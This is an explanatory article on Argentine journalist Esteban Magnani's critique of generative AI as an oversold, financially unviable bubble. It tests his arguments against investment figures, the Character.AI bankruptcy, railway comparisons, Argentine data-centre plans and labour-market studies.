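# Esteban Magnani's Página/12 columns on generative AI and the AI hype cycle

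## Who Magnani is and how he explained digital platforms before ChatGPT

Esteban Magnani (born 1973) is an Argentine journalist and university teacher who writes about technology, mostly the money and power behind it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has criticized the AI industry, which he thinks oversells its products and spends far more than it can earn back. He was writing about technology companies long before that, and much of his current argument grew out of an older one about Google, Facebook and the advertising market.

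He studied communication at the University of Buenos Aires and took a master's degree in media and communication in London. Herder's *Esteban Magnani*, a publisher's profile of him, lists teaching posts at the University of Buenos Aires and the National University of Rafaela, where he ran the degree in audiovisual and digital media from 2016 to 2021. His work at Rafaela led to *Cultura, sociedad y tecnologías digitales* (2023), a course book he wrote with Ricardo Diviani, Mariana Maestri and Sebastián Stra. As a journalist, he has written for the newspaper Página/12 and magazines such as Anfibia, Acción and El Dipló, and he presented the technology segment on the public television news from 2012 to 2015. He has also published short stories, two novels and several books on the history of science.

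The Buenos Aires publisher Autoría released Magnani's two earlier books on digital technology, *Tensión en la red* ("Tension in the Net", 2014) and *La jaula del confort* ("The Comfort Cage", 2019). The second book's subtitle is a question about who makes your decisions. In Infobae's *Esteban Magnani* (2026), an interview for the magazine DEF, he said that a later book, *La mano invisible detrás del algoritmo* ("The Invisible Hand behind the Algorithm"), deals with what remains once the technological smoke clears.

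Página/12 is a left-leaning Argentine daily with a print edition, several regional editions and various supplements. Magnani's columns appear in Cash, its economics supplement, rather than on a technology page. In his 13 September column there, *IA Generativa*, Magnani (2026) described generative AI as an all-or-nothing bet by companies and the US government.

This account uses only that column's headline and summary. For his thinking before ChatGPT, it relies on two longer texts from academic journals. *Datos y tecnología digital* (Ayala, 2021) is an interview in which Soledad Ayala of the National University of Quilmes asked him about data, politics and schools. *Reseña de The age of surveillance capitalism* (Magnani, 2020) is his review of that book.

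### Two kinds of AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is generative AI trained to predict text. During training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely next time. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, and can follow a question with an answer. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers to make it usable as an assistant.

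When Magnani talked about AI in 2020 and 2021, he mostly meant programs that use records of what people have done to estimate what they will do next, such as whether they will click on an advertisement. These programs select what each person sees and, unlike ChatGPT, need not write anything.

### From the dot-com crash to the advertising business

Magnani's history of the platforms (companies whose online services connect users, advertisers or sellers and collect data on them) starts with the surplus capital of the 1990s, an account he takes from Nick Srnicek's book *Platform Capitalism*. He told Ayala that investors had accumulated more capital than they could profitably use while neoliberal governments were loosening controls, so they turned to telecommunications and the internet. Their money led to thousands of start-ups, even though nobody had a clear business model. Magnani admits he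 is simplifying when he says that the internet had until then grown as a network led by its own community and that it changed course after this investment.

He sees 2001 as the turning point, when the dot-com crash exposed a bubble much larger than the business of the time could support, although share prices had begun to fall in 2000. The survivors, especially Google, then realised that data was "a gold mine" when combined with AI.

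The review describes how this happened at Google. In 1998 the company's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published a search algorithm that judged a page's relevance partly by the links other sites made to it. Each link was a person's decision, so the algorithm pooled the judgement of the people who made them. It was a technical breakthrough, but it earned no money. The founders even considered selling the company for $750,000, but the offer was refused.

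Advertising saved them. Google could see what a person was searching for, show a matching advertisement, and record whether the person clicked. It could then change the advertisement's colour, argument, typeface or time of day and try again, on millions of people a day. Magnani describes the platform as a gigantic laboratory. He puts Google's advertising revenue at $86 million in 2001 and $3.5 billion in 2004, the year it went public. (Google's accounts show total revenue of about $3.2 billion for 2004, but the growth is steep with either figure.) By 2019 its parent company, Alphabet, had annual revenue of almost $162 billion, more than 80 percent of it from advertising.

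He writes that other companies watched this with envy and began adapting their own businesses to it. He still gives that envy a large role. In 2026 he told Infobae that everyone in the industry wants to repeat the formula of Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, with astronomical financing.

Facebook, which dates from 2004, exploited data in the same way, and Amazon later took its own share of online advertising. In Magnani's account, large media companies that had looked indestructible began to lose income as a result, which affected everything they did, including their influence on society. He gives Ayala no figures and does not separate the advertising that Google and Facebook captured from the press's other losses, such as the classified notices that moved to free websites. The media's loss of income is hard to dispute, but the interview does not establish how much of it those two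 companies caused.

### From selling advertisements to steering people

The winners had cash, data and a method that worked, and they looked for other markets. Apple and Microsoft had different businesses but saw the same need to gather data and develop AI. The target markets Magnani lists include streaming, financial services, transport, health and education.

In 2021, during the pandemic, Magnani worried most about schools. Governments with shrinking education budgets did not know how to modernise, and Google or Microsoft offered them a ready-made platform, sometimes for free. He argued that in return the companies got information about what pupils found difficult, liked and discussed with friends. He expected companies to use such records later to judge whether someone was employable or how risky it was to lend them money, but he gave no example of this happening. He did describe a case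 in Catalonia, where parents began to question a contract with Google only when they had to give their consent.

He also had a practical alternative in mind. Argentine universities were already running Moodle, a teaching platform, on servers in the country. Moodle is free software, so anyone may inspect and change its code. The government was giving secondary schools laptops that came with Huayra, an operating system Argentines had designed for their own students. Earlier machines had come with Windows. He thought that local servers create local work and knowledge, and that a country that simply takes what the companies sell ends up in "a new form of dependence".

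The larger claim in the interview is that a company with enough records of what a person and similar people have done can estimate what that person will do next. It can then pick a stimulus to encourage the behaviour it wants, such as a friend's post, an article that will make the person angry, or an offer that expires in a few minutes. Anyone with the data, the algorithms and a channel to the public can do this for a product or a political party.

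Magnani was already interested in politics in 2017, when he opened an article in the journal *Nueva Sociedad* by citing Jaime Durán Barba, the Ecuadorian consultant behind Mauricio Macri's victories in Buenos Aires and then in Argentina. Durán Barba estimated that no more than 10 percent of Latin American voters were informed. With Ayala, Magnani used the example of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign using Facebook data. By his account, the firm first set aside the states Trump could not win and the voters who would never change their minds. Among the rest, it looked for people whose traits suggested that the right stimulus might move them. It took its categories from a personality test but did not need to test everyone, because it could infer a personality from musical tastes, photographs and shared articles. It then fitted the message to the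 personality. If people would never vote for Trump, the firm tried to keep them from voting for Hillary Clinton. Magnani describes posts, visible only in some neighbourhoods, that reminded Black voters of things Clinton had said about Black Americans.

Magnani cites an investigation by Britain's Channel 4 that found a correlation between the firm's leaked databases and the neighbourhoods where Black turnout fell. This is weak evidence that the messages reduced turnout, because a campaign sends such messages to places where it already expects voters to waver, and turnout could have fallen in 2016 because Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot. Magnani says that politics and history were also decisive, that white workers had tired of both parties, and that the firm detected this discontent and amplified it.

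He doubted that individuals could do much about any of it. He recommended a phone without social networks, a search engine that keeps few records, and free software, and he followed some of this advice himself. But people can lose their jobs if they refuse to use Google or WhatsApp at all. He wanted states to act, preferably together, as the European Union was trying to do. He told Ayala that governments make food companies print what is in their products, but no authority even issues a warning about the phone everyone carries, which works like an open bag of sweets.

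### What he took from Zuboff and what he disputed

Much of this vocabulary comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* appeared in 2019. Zuboff argues that companies treat human experience as free raw material. They turn it into data, use part of the data to improve their services, and keep the rest as a "behavioural surplus". They make predictions from this surplus and sell them in a market for people's future behaviour.

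Magnani accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that the companies' apparent mistakes and excesses are part of the business model, and that the companies can tolerate having to apologize and pay fines. He connects the thesis to an older Marxist idea, accumulation by dispossession, in which capital expands by seizing what it did not previously own. Land was once the obvious example, and Magnani adds actions, desires and emotions in the form of data. He also likes Zuboff's example of Pokémon Go, the 2016 phone game in which players hunt for creatures in real streets. Shops paid for each visitor the game brought them, as advertisers pay for clicks.

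He also credits Zuboff with avoiding a crude picture of manipulation as a force from outside. Companies use data to find weak points in a person's desires and frustrations, and influence the person through them. Most people join willingly because the tools do make life easier. When convenience isn't enough, work, school and friends add pressure, and then companies warn that the service may not work properly for anyone who rejects the terms.

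His objection concerns B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who held that human behaviour differs from a rat's only in the number of variables involved. Skinner could make a rat predictable with levers, cheese and electric shocks. To do the same with people, he would have needed a laboratory that recorded everything without being noticed, and according to Zuboff the platforms have now built something like it. Skinner thought freedom was only a name for our ignorance of what causes behaviour, so it would disappear with enough data.

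Magnani points out that this puts Zuboff in an awkward position. If Skinner was right, people have no freedom for surveillance capitalism to take away. If he was wrong, Zuboff needs another explanation of why data give companies such power over behaviour. Magnani wanted a theory that accounts for this power without reducing people to predictable machines, but he writes that this answer "never arrives, at least in the book".

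The objection also applies to his own account. Alphabet's revenue proves that advertisers will pay for targeting, but not that targeting controls anyone, since an advertisement that works slightly better than a newspaper page is already worth buying. Magnani writes that platforms have been able to test Skinner's hypothesis, and refers to an experiment in which Facebook encouraged Americans to vote. The experiment raised turnout by well under one percentage point, which is enough to matter in a close election but far short of the control Skinner had over a rat. Magnani grants in the review that certainty about future behaviour may be unreachable, and remarks that many of the people who celebrate these tools know little science. Yet a year later he told Ayala that 5G mobile networks would connect toothbrushes and coffee makers and make existing data collection look crude, which was close to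 the telecoms industry's own sales pitch. In these years he questioned what companies wanted to do with their technology much more than whether it worked as well as they said.

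## Why Magnani thinks generative AI is oversold and cannot pay for itself

By 2026 Magnani doubted the companies' products and finances as well as their motives. He still made his older argument about data. On 28 August, in *Como te ven te pagan* (roughly "How They See You Is How They Pay You"), Magnani (2026) described platforms that use algorithms to calculate the most a customer will pay and the least a worker will accept, a system that is harmful because it works. In his columns on generative AI that southern spring, he worried instead that the technology cannot earn what its investors need.

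The title of his 13 September column asks whether generative AI is business or Russian roulette. In the summary, Magnani says the risk is growing because investment is not stopping and the industry's financial ties to the rest of the economy are getting closer. In the DEF interview, which Infobae published on 21 November, he said that AI is Russian roulette and that if it blows up, it takes the economy with it. His tone hardened over those months, but his position stayed the same. He had changed more since 2021, when he was still repeating the telecoms industry's forecasts for 5G.

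### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters voiced by a large language model, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two weeks later, in *Quedaron al desnudo los números inviables de una empresa de IAG*, Magnani (2026) wrote that the case had exposed the company's unviable finances. He described a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least $1 billion, that never came close to a profitable model and faced lawsuits over its users' mental health and over intellectual property. The DEF interviewer later asked him about a recent article on a bankrupt AI company, very likely this column, but did not name the company or the newspaper.

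Character.AI's court papers support Magnani's financial argument. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company told the court its high costs, together with possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash. The company also said it had a large and engaged user base, so popularity was not the problem. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company had made its product worse and was still burning through cash.

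A single bankruptcy can't prove what Koebler's title claims. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, several families had sued Character.AI, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. Lawsuits like these could bankrupt a company even if its technology cost very little to run. Character.AI also sold entertainment to individuals, while the larger AI companies earn much of their money from businesses. And it filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer, so its bankruptcy is less final than the Spanish word "quiebra" makes it sound.

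### The argument in the DEF interview

Magnani told DEF that, as a technology journalist, he ends up talking more about economics than about what technology can do. He said that companies copying the Google and Meta formula with vast funding discover they can make a lot of money in the meantime, even if the product is neither viable nor sustainable. He calls this techno-financial logic ("lógica tecnofinanciera"), a technology business centred on speculation. It rewards companies for presenting tools as much more capable than they are.

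He also considers the investment in data centres wildly excessive. To recover it, he said, the technology would have to cost much less, work infinitely better and set off a colossal revolution in productivity. He thinks so much profit could come only from wages, with employers replacing workers on a massive scale and paying AI companies a subscription instead. That would cause a social and economic collapse and leave the AI companies with nobody to sell to.

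On this reasoning, investors lose whether or not the tools work, because employers won't pay enough for tools that disappoint, and tools that succeed will ruin the market. But Magnani told DEF that useful tools will remain once the hype fades, along with bubbles, scams and promises that nobody will ever keep.

Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI illustrates Magnani's point about making money in the meantime better than the company's bankruptcy does. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Much of that money went to the company's investors, who did well even though the business never paid for itself. But Google was not simply speculating, since one of the founders, Noam Shazeer, went on to help lead the work on Gemini, Google's main AI model.

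### Capable tools and profitable ones

"Oversold" can mean that the tools do less than their makers promise, or that they earn less. The first claim has become much harder to defend. On 20 November 2026, the day before the interview appeared, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

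That doesn't mean the tool will do an accountant's job, or that anyone will pay enough for it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A proof is verifiable because a program can check it and reject it if one step fails, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the failures. No program can check in the same way whether a company should enter a new market, or whether a lawyer has understood a client correctly. Software is in between, because tests catch many errors but don't show whether the program was worth writing.

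Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This matters for Magnani's argument because data-centre chips age fast. If a hospital or a bank takes ten years to reorganise its work around AI, the benefits may be enormous but arrive too late to repay whoever bought the chips in 2026.

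The industry keeps meeting his condition that the technology must cost much less. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Lower prices attract customers, but they also mean a company must sell far more to earn the same revenue.

Martín-Iglesias (2026), a colleague at Magnani's supplement, separates the two charges more sharply than Magnani does. *Crónica de una burbuja anuncIAda* calls the technological revolution indisputable and describes the bubble as one of expected profits and of financing for capacity that does not yet exist.

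### What it would take to earn the money back

Magnani gives DEF no figures for this step, but public ones can illustrate it. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, the four companies must recover $148 billion a year from the 2026 total of about $740 billion, before they pay for electricity or staff. That is equal to about three million annual salaries of $50,000.

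OpenAI, the best-known company in the field, had annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) of about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That is about a third of the $148 billion. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Adding its revenue to that of the big four would count some of the same dollars twice, because OpenAI rents computing power from some of them.

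Three million salaries is a low estimate in some ways, because investors want a return as well as their money back, and the companies will not stop buying after 2026. Política Argentina's *¿La inteligencia artificial está en una burbuja por los data centers?* (2026) cites a far higher figure from the consultancy Bain & Company, which calculates that by 2031 the sector would need about $6 trillion a year to justify the planned pace of investment.

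| Assumption | Revenue needed per year | Equivalent in salaries of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 spending recovered over five years | $148 billion | 3 million |
| The same, with a 10 percent annual return | $195 billion | 3.9 million |
| The same spending repeated every year | $740 billion from the fifth year | 14.8 million |
| Bain's figure for 2031, from Política Argentina | $6 trillion | 120 million |

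Bain's number is much larger partly because it concerns a bigger future industry, and because revenue has to cover running costs and profit as well as equipment. The first three rows leave out running costs and assume that the AI company collects the full salary of every worker it replaces. No employer would replace a worker without saving money, and if the employer keeps half the salary, the number of jobs AI has to replace doubles.

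Other considerations lower the estimate. The $740 billion also pays for ordinary cloud computing, for the systems that choose advertisements and, at Amazon, for warehouses. The same four companies spent roughly $150 billion in 2023, when the AI build-out had barely begun, so they would spend a good part of the total without it. Meta can recover some of its spending without selling AI if better models make its advertisements more effective.

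The money could instead come from employers who keep their workers. If they paid $123 a month for an AI subscription for each of 100 million workers, that would also bring in $148 billion a year, and the subscription would only need to make each worker a little more productive. Magnani's claim that the profit must come from mass replacement is therefore wrong for the 2026 spending on its own. It becomes more plausible towards the bottom of the table, where it is hard to imagine subscriptions for assistants adding up to trillions.

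### The comparison with railways

Magnani told DEF that investment in AI is a larger share of GDP than countries historically put into railways, which were unquestionably useful but still created a bubble. He is right about the railway bubble. British railway shares fell by about two-thirds between their peak in 1845 and 1850, though the railways continued to operate.

The first half is wrong for railways, the best-known case. B. R. Mitchell (1964), in *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth*, put British railway investment at almost 7 percent of national income in 1847. In the United States, railways took roughly a fifth of capital formation in the 1870s and somewhat less in the 1880s. Capital formation was about a fifth of output, so railway investment was 3 or 4 percent of GDP. The big four's $740 billion is a little over 2 percent of US GDP in 2026, even counting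 what they spend abroad and on things other than AI. Including other companies' spending would narrow the gap with the American railways but would not close the gap with Britain in 1847.

Magnani would have had a stronger case if he had compared AI investment with the boom he described to Ayala, which ended in the dot-com crash. US telecoms companies invested a little over 1 percent of GDP at the boom's height in 2000, and AI investment has clearly passed that share.

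Data centres may also become outdated faster than railways did, which helps his case. Victorian investors lost money on lines that carried passengers for a century or more. A data centre's building and power connection may last for decades, but its chips, which are much of the cost, may be obsolete in about five years. Data centre investment is a smaller share of GDP than railway investment was, but it can be harder to recover if the owners have to spend the money again so soon.

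### Whether replaced workers mean lost customers

The last step of the argument treats a lost wage as lost demand. But when an employer replaces a $50,000 worker with a $25,000 subscription, the other $25,000 still exists. The employer may keep it as profit, pay the remaining staff more, or cut prices because competitors have also replaced workers, leaving customers more to spend elsewhere. The AI company also spends its share, on engineers, electricity and builders.

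Magnani could answer that the money comes back to different people. Shareholders are on average richer than the workers who lost their jobs, and richer people spend less of each extra dollar. Lower prices do little for someone without an income, and new jobs may take years to appear, or may appear in another country. Demand could fall for a time if companies replaced workers quickly and governments did nothing.

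It would have to happen on a huge scale, though. Three million salaries of $50,000 come to less than 1 percent of what American households spend in a year. A collapse would require something closer to the 120 million salaries in Bain's row, and nearly all of that revenue would have to come from wages. Magnani has shown only that one extreme way of repaying the investment would defeat itself.

Companies could still cut their payrolls even if doing so is self-defeating for business as a whole. Each company has a reason to make cuts because it keeps all the money it saves, while the loss of its former workers' spending is spread across every business in the economy.

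### The warnings he cites, and who might survive a crash

Magnani told DEF, without naming any documents, that Deutsche Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England warn that there will be at least a "correction", a moderate fall in prices. Their best-known warnings, from the autumn of 2025, are more conditional. The Bank of England said in October that the risk of a sharp correction had increased and that AI companies' valuations looked stretched. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the same month that the AI boom might end as the dot-com boom had, but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because the companies were not relying on debt. George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank wrote in September that AI spending was keeping the United States out of recession, but could continue to do so only if it kept accelerating, which he considered highly unlikely.

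None of them said a fall was certain or endorsed the idea that AI would destroy its own market. But Gourinchas's reassurance now looks much weaker. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank now calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one area is more likely to spread. Magnani made a similar point in September about the industry's ties to the rest of the economy, and it is the best-supported part of his financial case.

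A crash would not necessarily prove that the generative AI business is unviable. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value after the dot-com peak, and the company went on to dominate online shopping and cloud computing. Google later bought optical fibre that bankrupt telecoms companies had laid and never used. Magnani writes in his own history of the platforms that the survivors found their business model during the crash of 2001.

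Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are better placed than OpenAI to repeat this because they have income from other businesses. They have less to spare than they used to, though. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in. If the four companies survived a crash, they could buy failed competitors' data centres for a fraction of the construction cost and charge prices that would never have repaid the original investors. Magnani could then be right about the bubble, and the companies he criticises could still end up with fewer rivals.

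## Who controls AI, and what Magnani says it does to work, journalism and education in Argentina

If the largest technology companies have fewer rivals after a crash, Argentina will have fewer suppliers to choose from. Magnani was already worried about this when he spoke to Ayala in 2021, with Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft in mind. In 2026 he also gives the US government a role. He told DEF in November, in the interview on Infobae, that the United States had gone all in.

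### Chips, data centres, models and data

A company that wants to offer something like ChatGPT needs chips, data centres to house them, a trained model, and data to train it on. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold more than 60 percent of the world's cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known models, and Google and Meta hold enormous amounts of data about people. Magnani's older complaint was about the data, and he now criticises spending that goes mostly on chips and data centres.

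Cecilia Rikap, an Argentine economist at University College London, has a fuller theory of how this affects countries like Argentina. Her *Teoría de la dependencia digital* (2026) breaks AI down into code, data and processors, and describes AI models as a statistical technique for measuring and classifying. Argentina has plenty of people who can write the code, but much less of the data and almost none of the processors.

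The book's title recalls dependency theory, which Latin American economists and sociologists developed in the 1960s. They blamed the region's poverty on the terms of its trade with rich countries. The region exported raw materials and imported machines that it seldom learned to make.

Rikap had already argued in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can steer AI companies they do not own. A cloud company invests in a start-up, which spends much of the money on renting the investor's computers and may then sell its model through the investor's online store. The start-up remains formally independent but can't easily leave the investor. Customers can also become dependent on a supplier. If a bank in Córdoba rents a model, its engineers learn how to use the supplier's service but not how to build one. This is close to what Magnani meant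 in 2021 when he said that local servers create local knowledge.

Mercado Libre is an awkward case for both of them. Marcos Galperin started the company in Buenos Aires in 1999, and it became Latin America's largest online retailer while renting computing power from Amazon and Google. Depending on foreign infrastructure hasn't stopped it from making a great deal of money or competing with Amazon. Such dependence can expose a country to a supplier's prices and decisions without keeping it poor.

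Chinese companies have also weakened American control of the models. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of many of their models. An Argentine university could run one of these on its own servers, as it already runs Moodle, and no supplier could then raise the price, withdraw the service or read the students' questions. That would give Magnani much of what he wanted in 2021, but the university would still have to import the chips. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't inspect such a model the way they can inspect Moodle's code.

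Building a regional model doesn't remove the dependence either. Chile's national AI centre developed Latam-GPT with institutions from across Latin America, but built it on Llama, a model Meta had already trained.

### The American bet and the Patagonian data centres

Part of the US government's role in the bet is public. A July 2025 executive order set up a programme to export American AI to friendly countries as a package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. That November, the United States and Argentina announced a framework for a trade agreement, in which Argentina agreed not to discriminate against American digital services and to recognise the United States as an adequate destination for Argentines' personal data. Magnani had hoped that states would regulate the platforms together, and these commitments leave Argentina less room to do so.

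The phrase "all or nothing" in his September column overstates Washington's role, though, because most of the money is private. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, White House adviser David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout. A government can still feel forced to rescue an industry after promising not to, as several did with their banks in 2008.

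Argentina joined the boom in October 2025, when OpenAI and Sur Energy, a young Argentine company, signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia. The companies said it could involve up to $25 billion in investment and 500 megawatts of power. If it ran at that power all year, it would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, or some 3 percent of Argentina's electricity.

Argentina's attractions for data center builders are mostly physical. Reuters' *Tech companies look to Argentina's windswept Patagonia to build massive data centers* (2026) lists cool temperatures, renewable energy, shale gas and empty land. The foreign ministry's online paper *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial* (2026) makes a broader case, counting skilled people and a robust education and science system among the country's advantages. But President Javier Milei vetoed laws to raise university funding in 2024 and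 2025, although Congress overrode the second veto.

A year after the letter, the news site AgendAR was unimpressed. The headline of its *La IA y la Argentina* (2026) calls the period "a year of letter of intent", and the illustration's file name translates as "data and wind, connection interrupted". Perfil's *El mapa de los data centers de Argentina* (2026) counts 67 registered data centres, but this total includes announced projects as well as working installations, so it is a poor measure of the country's computing power. Perfil also describes growing disputes over the centres' environmental impact, the conditions for expansion and the resources they use, which include Patagonia's water.

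None of this would give Argentina much control over AI. Under the 2025 plan, OpenAI would buy the computing power, the chips would come from abroad, and the users could be anywhere. Argentina would supply energy and land. In return it would get construction work, perhaps a few hundred permanent jobs, and some tax at a reduced rate. Projects that enter Milei's incentive scheme for large investments pay 25 percent corporate income tax instead of the usual top rate of 35 percent, and the scheme guarantees their tax terms for 30 years. A later government that wanted a better deal would have to wait for the guarantee to expire or go to arbitration.

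This looks like the trade that dependency theorists complained about, with electricity in place of beef or copper. It may still be worth doing, because Patagonia has more wind and gas than its power lines can carry to the cities, and a data centre could buy energy that would otherwise go unsold. Magnani doesn't discuss the Patagonian projects in the statements collected here, though DEF lists the environmental harm of data centres and AI's impact on Argentina among the subjects of its interview.

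OpenAI argued in October 2025 that AI will raise Argentine productivity. That can be true even if Rikap is right about ownership. Imported tractors, for example, made Argentine farmers more productive. How much of the gain a supplier can take depends on whether customers can switch. Several companies now sell capable models and others give them away, so an Argentine firm that rents one can keep most of the benefit. The firm would lose that advantage if only two or three suppliers remained.

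### Work

Besides the mass replacement of workers, Magnani wrote in his August column about platforms that calculate the lowest pay a worker will accept. This doesn't require generative AI. A delivery app records which offers each courier accepts, and a prediction program can use those records to estimate how likely the courier is to accept the next one. Suppose a delivery brings the app $5. If a courier accepts 90 percent of offers at $3 but only 30 percent at $2, the app would make an average of $1.80 per offer at $3 and 90 cents at $2, so it earns more by offering $3. Another courier may need the money more and accept 80 percent of offers at $2. The app would then average $2.40 per offer at $2, compared with at most $2 at $3, so it earns more by paying this courier less for the same trip.

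The best evidence on algorithmic pay comes from Britain, where *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. After Uber introduced algorithmic pay in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, and drivers' real hourly earnings fell. But the study can't prove that Uber set each driver's pay by what that driver would tolerate, and Uber denies doing so.

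Argentine couriers would have little protection if a platform lowered the pay it offered them. The labour reform that Milei's government sent to Congress in December 2025 treated platform drivers and couriers as independent workers, who have no minimum wage.

His claim about mass replacement is harder to apply to Argentina because wages there are low. An AI service that costs $2,000 a month would save money if it replaced an American on $5,000, but would lose money if it replaced an Argentine on $1,000. American companies set their prices in dollars, and Argentine employers will often find it cheaper to keep the worker. A $20 subscription that helps workers do their jobs would pay for itself if it made the American 0.4 percent more productive, but it would have to make the Argentine 2 percent more productive.

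The exception is Argentines who work for foreign clients, especially in software. Those clients compare the cost of an Argentine programmer with that of a model, and pay for both in dollars. Globant, a software company founded in Buenos Aires in 2003, began selling "AI Pods" in 2025. Instead of paying for programmers' hours, clients pay a monthly subscription for AI capacity that Globant's staff supervise. This closely resembles Magnani's picture of subscriptions replacing wages, except that an Argentine company sells the subscription. Globant also pays the mostly foreign companies whose models do the work.

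*Desafíos e impactos de la inteligencia artificial* (Costa, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023), a report by University of Buenos Aires researchers for the office of the chief of cabinet, includes a chapter on the labour market with an estimate for the software sector. A separate part covers the unions' perspective. The report came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

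Later studies try to cover the whole labour market. Researchers usually list the tasks in each occupation, score how well a language model could do each one, and add up the scores. If a model could do nearly everything in a job, they class the job as automatable. If it could do only some of the tasks, they expect it to help the worker. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024), a study for the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, applied this method to Latin America. It estimated that 2 to 5 percent of jobs were at risk of full automation. About a tenth of jobs could become more productive, but nearly half of the workers in them lacked the digital access to benefit.

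*Impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial generativa en el empleo asalariado registrado*, a study on the Argentine government's website, projects what would happen to registered private-sector employees if every employer fully adopted language models. According to the study, the real effect will probably arrive gradually and depend on investment, public policy and how companies reorganise work. The study covers only a little over six million people. It leaves out informal workers, who make up more than four in ten Argentine workers and whose dismissals employers don't have to register.

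These estimates don't suggest that employment in Argentina will collapse, but they are based on what models could do when the researchers wrote. Models have since become much more capable, so 2 to 5 percent probably underestimates what AI could now automate. Low wages and slow adoption are better reasons to doubt that mass replacement will come soon.

Magnani speaks of workers as a single group, while Rikap pays more attention to which workers lose. In an article for *Nueva Sociedad*, Rikap cites a McKinsey estimate that 30 percent of the tasks people do in the United States will be automated by 2030. The worst-paid workers are up to 14 times as likely as the best-paid to have to change jobs, and women are 1.5 times as likely as men. Those figures are American and already old. The pattern may be different in Argentina, where programmers are well paid by local standards.

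The heading above Magnani's September column pairs unprecedented investment with "increasingly impoverished societies". Argentina's recent figures don't fit that phrase. AI had very little to do with the official poverty rate, which fell from 52.9 percent in the first half of 2024 to 31.6 percent a year later, mainly because inflation slowed after a devaluation had pushed prices up.

### Journalism

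The statements by Magnani collected here include nothing on generative AI in newsrooms, and he may have written about it elsewhere.

Argentine journalists took up ChatGPT quickly. In a survey by Nota al Pie (2024), 88 of 107 journalists, or 82.2 percent, had used it. They saw that it could save time on repetitive tasks but thought a person had to check its work constantly. They did not see it as an immediate threat to their trade, and most wanted specific training. Newsrooms had almost no clear policies, which suggests journalists were mostly trying the tool on their own initiative.

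The sample is small, and "had used" includes someone who tried ChatGPT once. The answers also date from 2024, when a chatbot could draft a headline or tidy a transcript but was a poor substitute for a reporter. They show how the technology entered newsrooms, but they don't reliably show how worried journalists are now.

By April 2026, the Buenos Aires press union SiPreBA was linking AI to job protection. *La inteligencia artificial en tiempos de modernización laboral* (Fundación Heinrich Böll, 2026), the union's report, opens with an editorial on the journalists' statute, a 1944 decree that became law in 1946. The government's labour reform had put the statute at risk, and Congress had extended it until 31 December to allow time to debate updating it. The union concedes that some of the statute's articles no longer serve a purpose, but wants to keep its protections for employment and freedom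 of expression. It accuses media companies of wanting journalists to do unprotected piecework.

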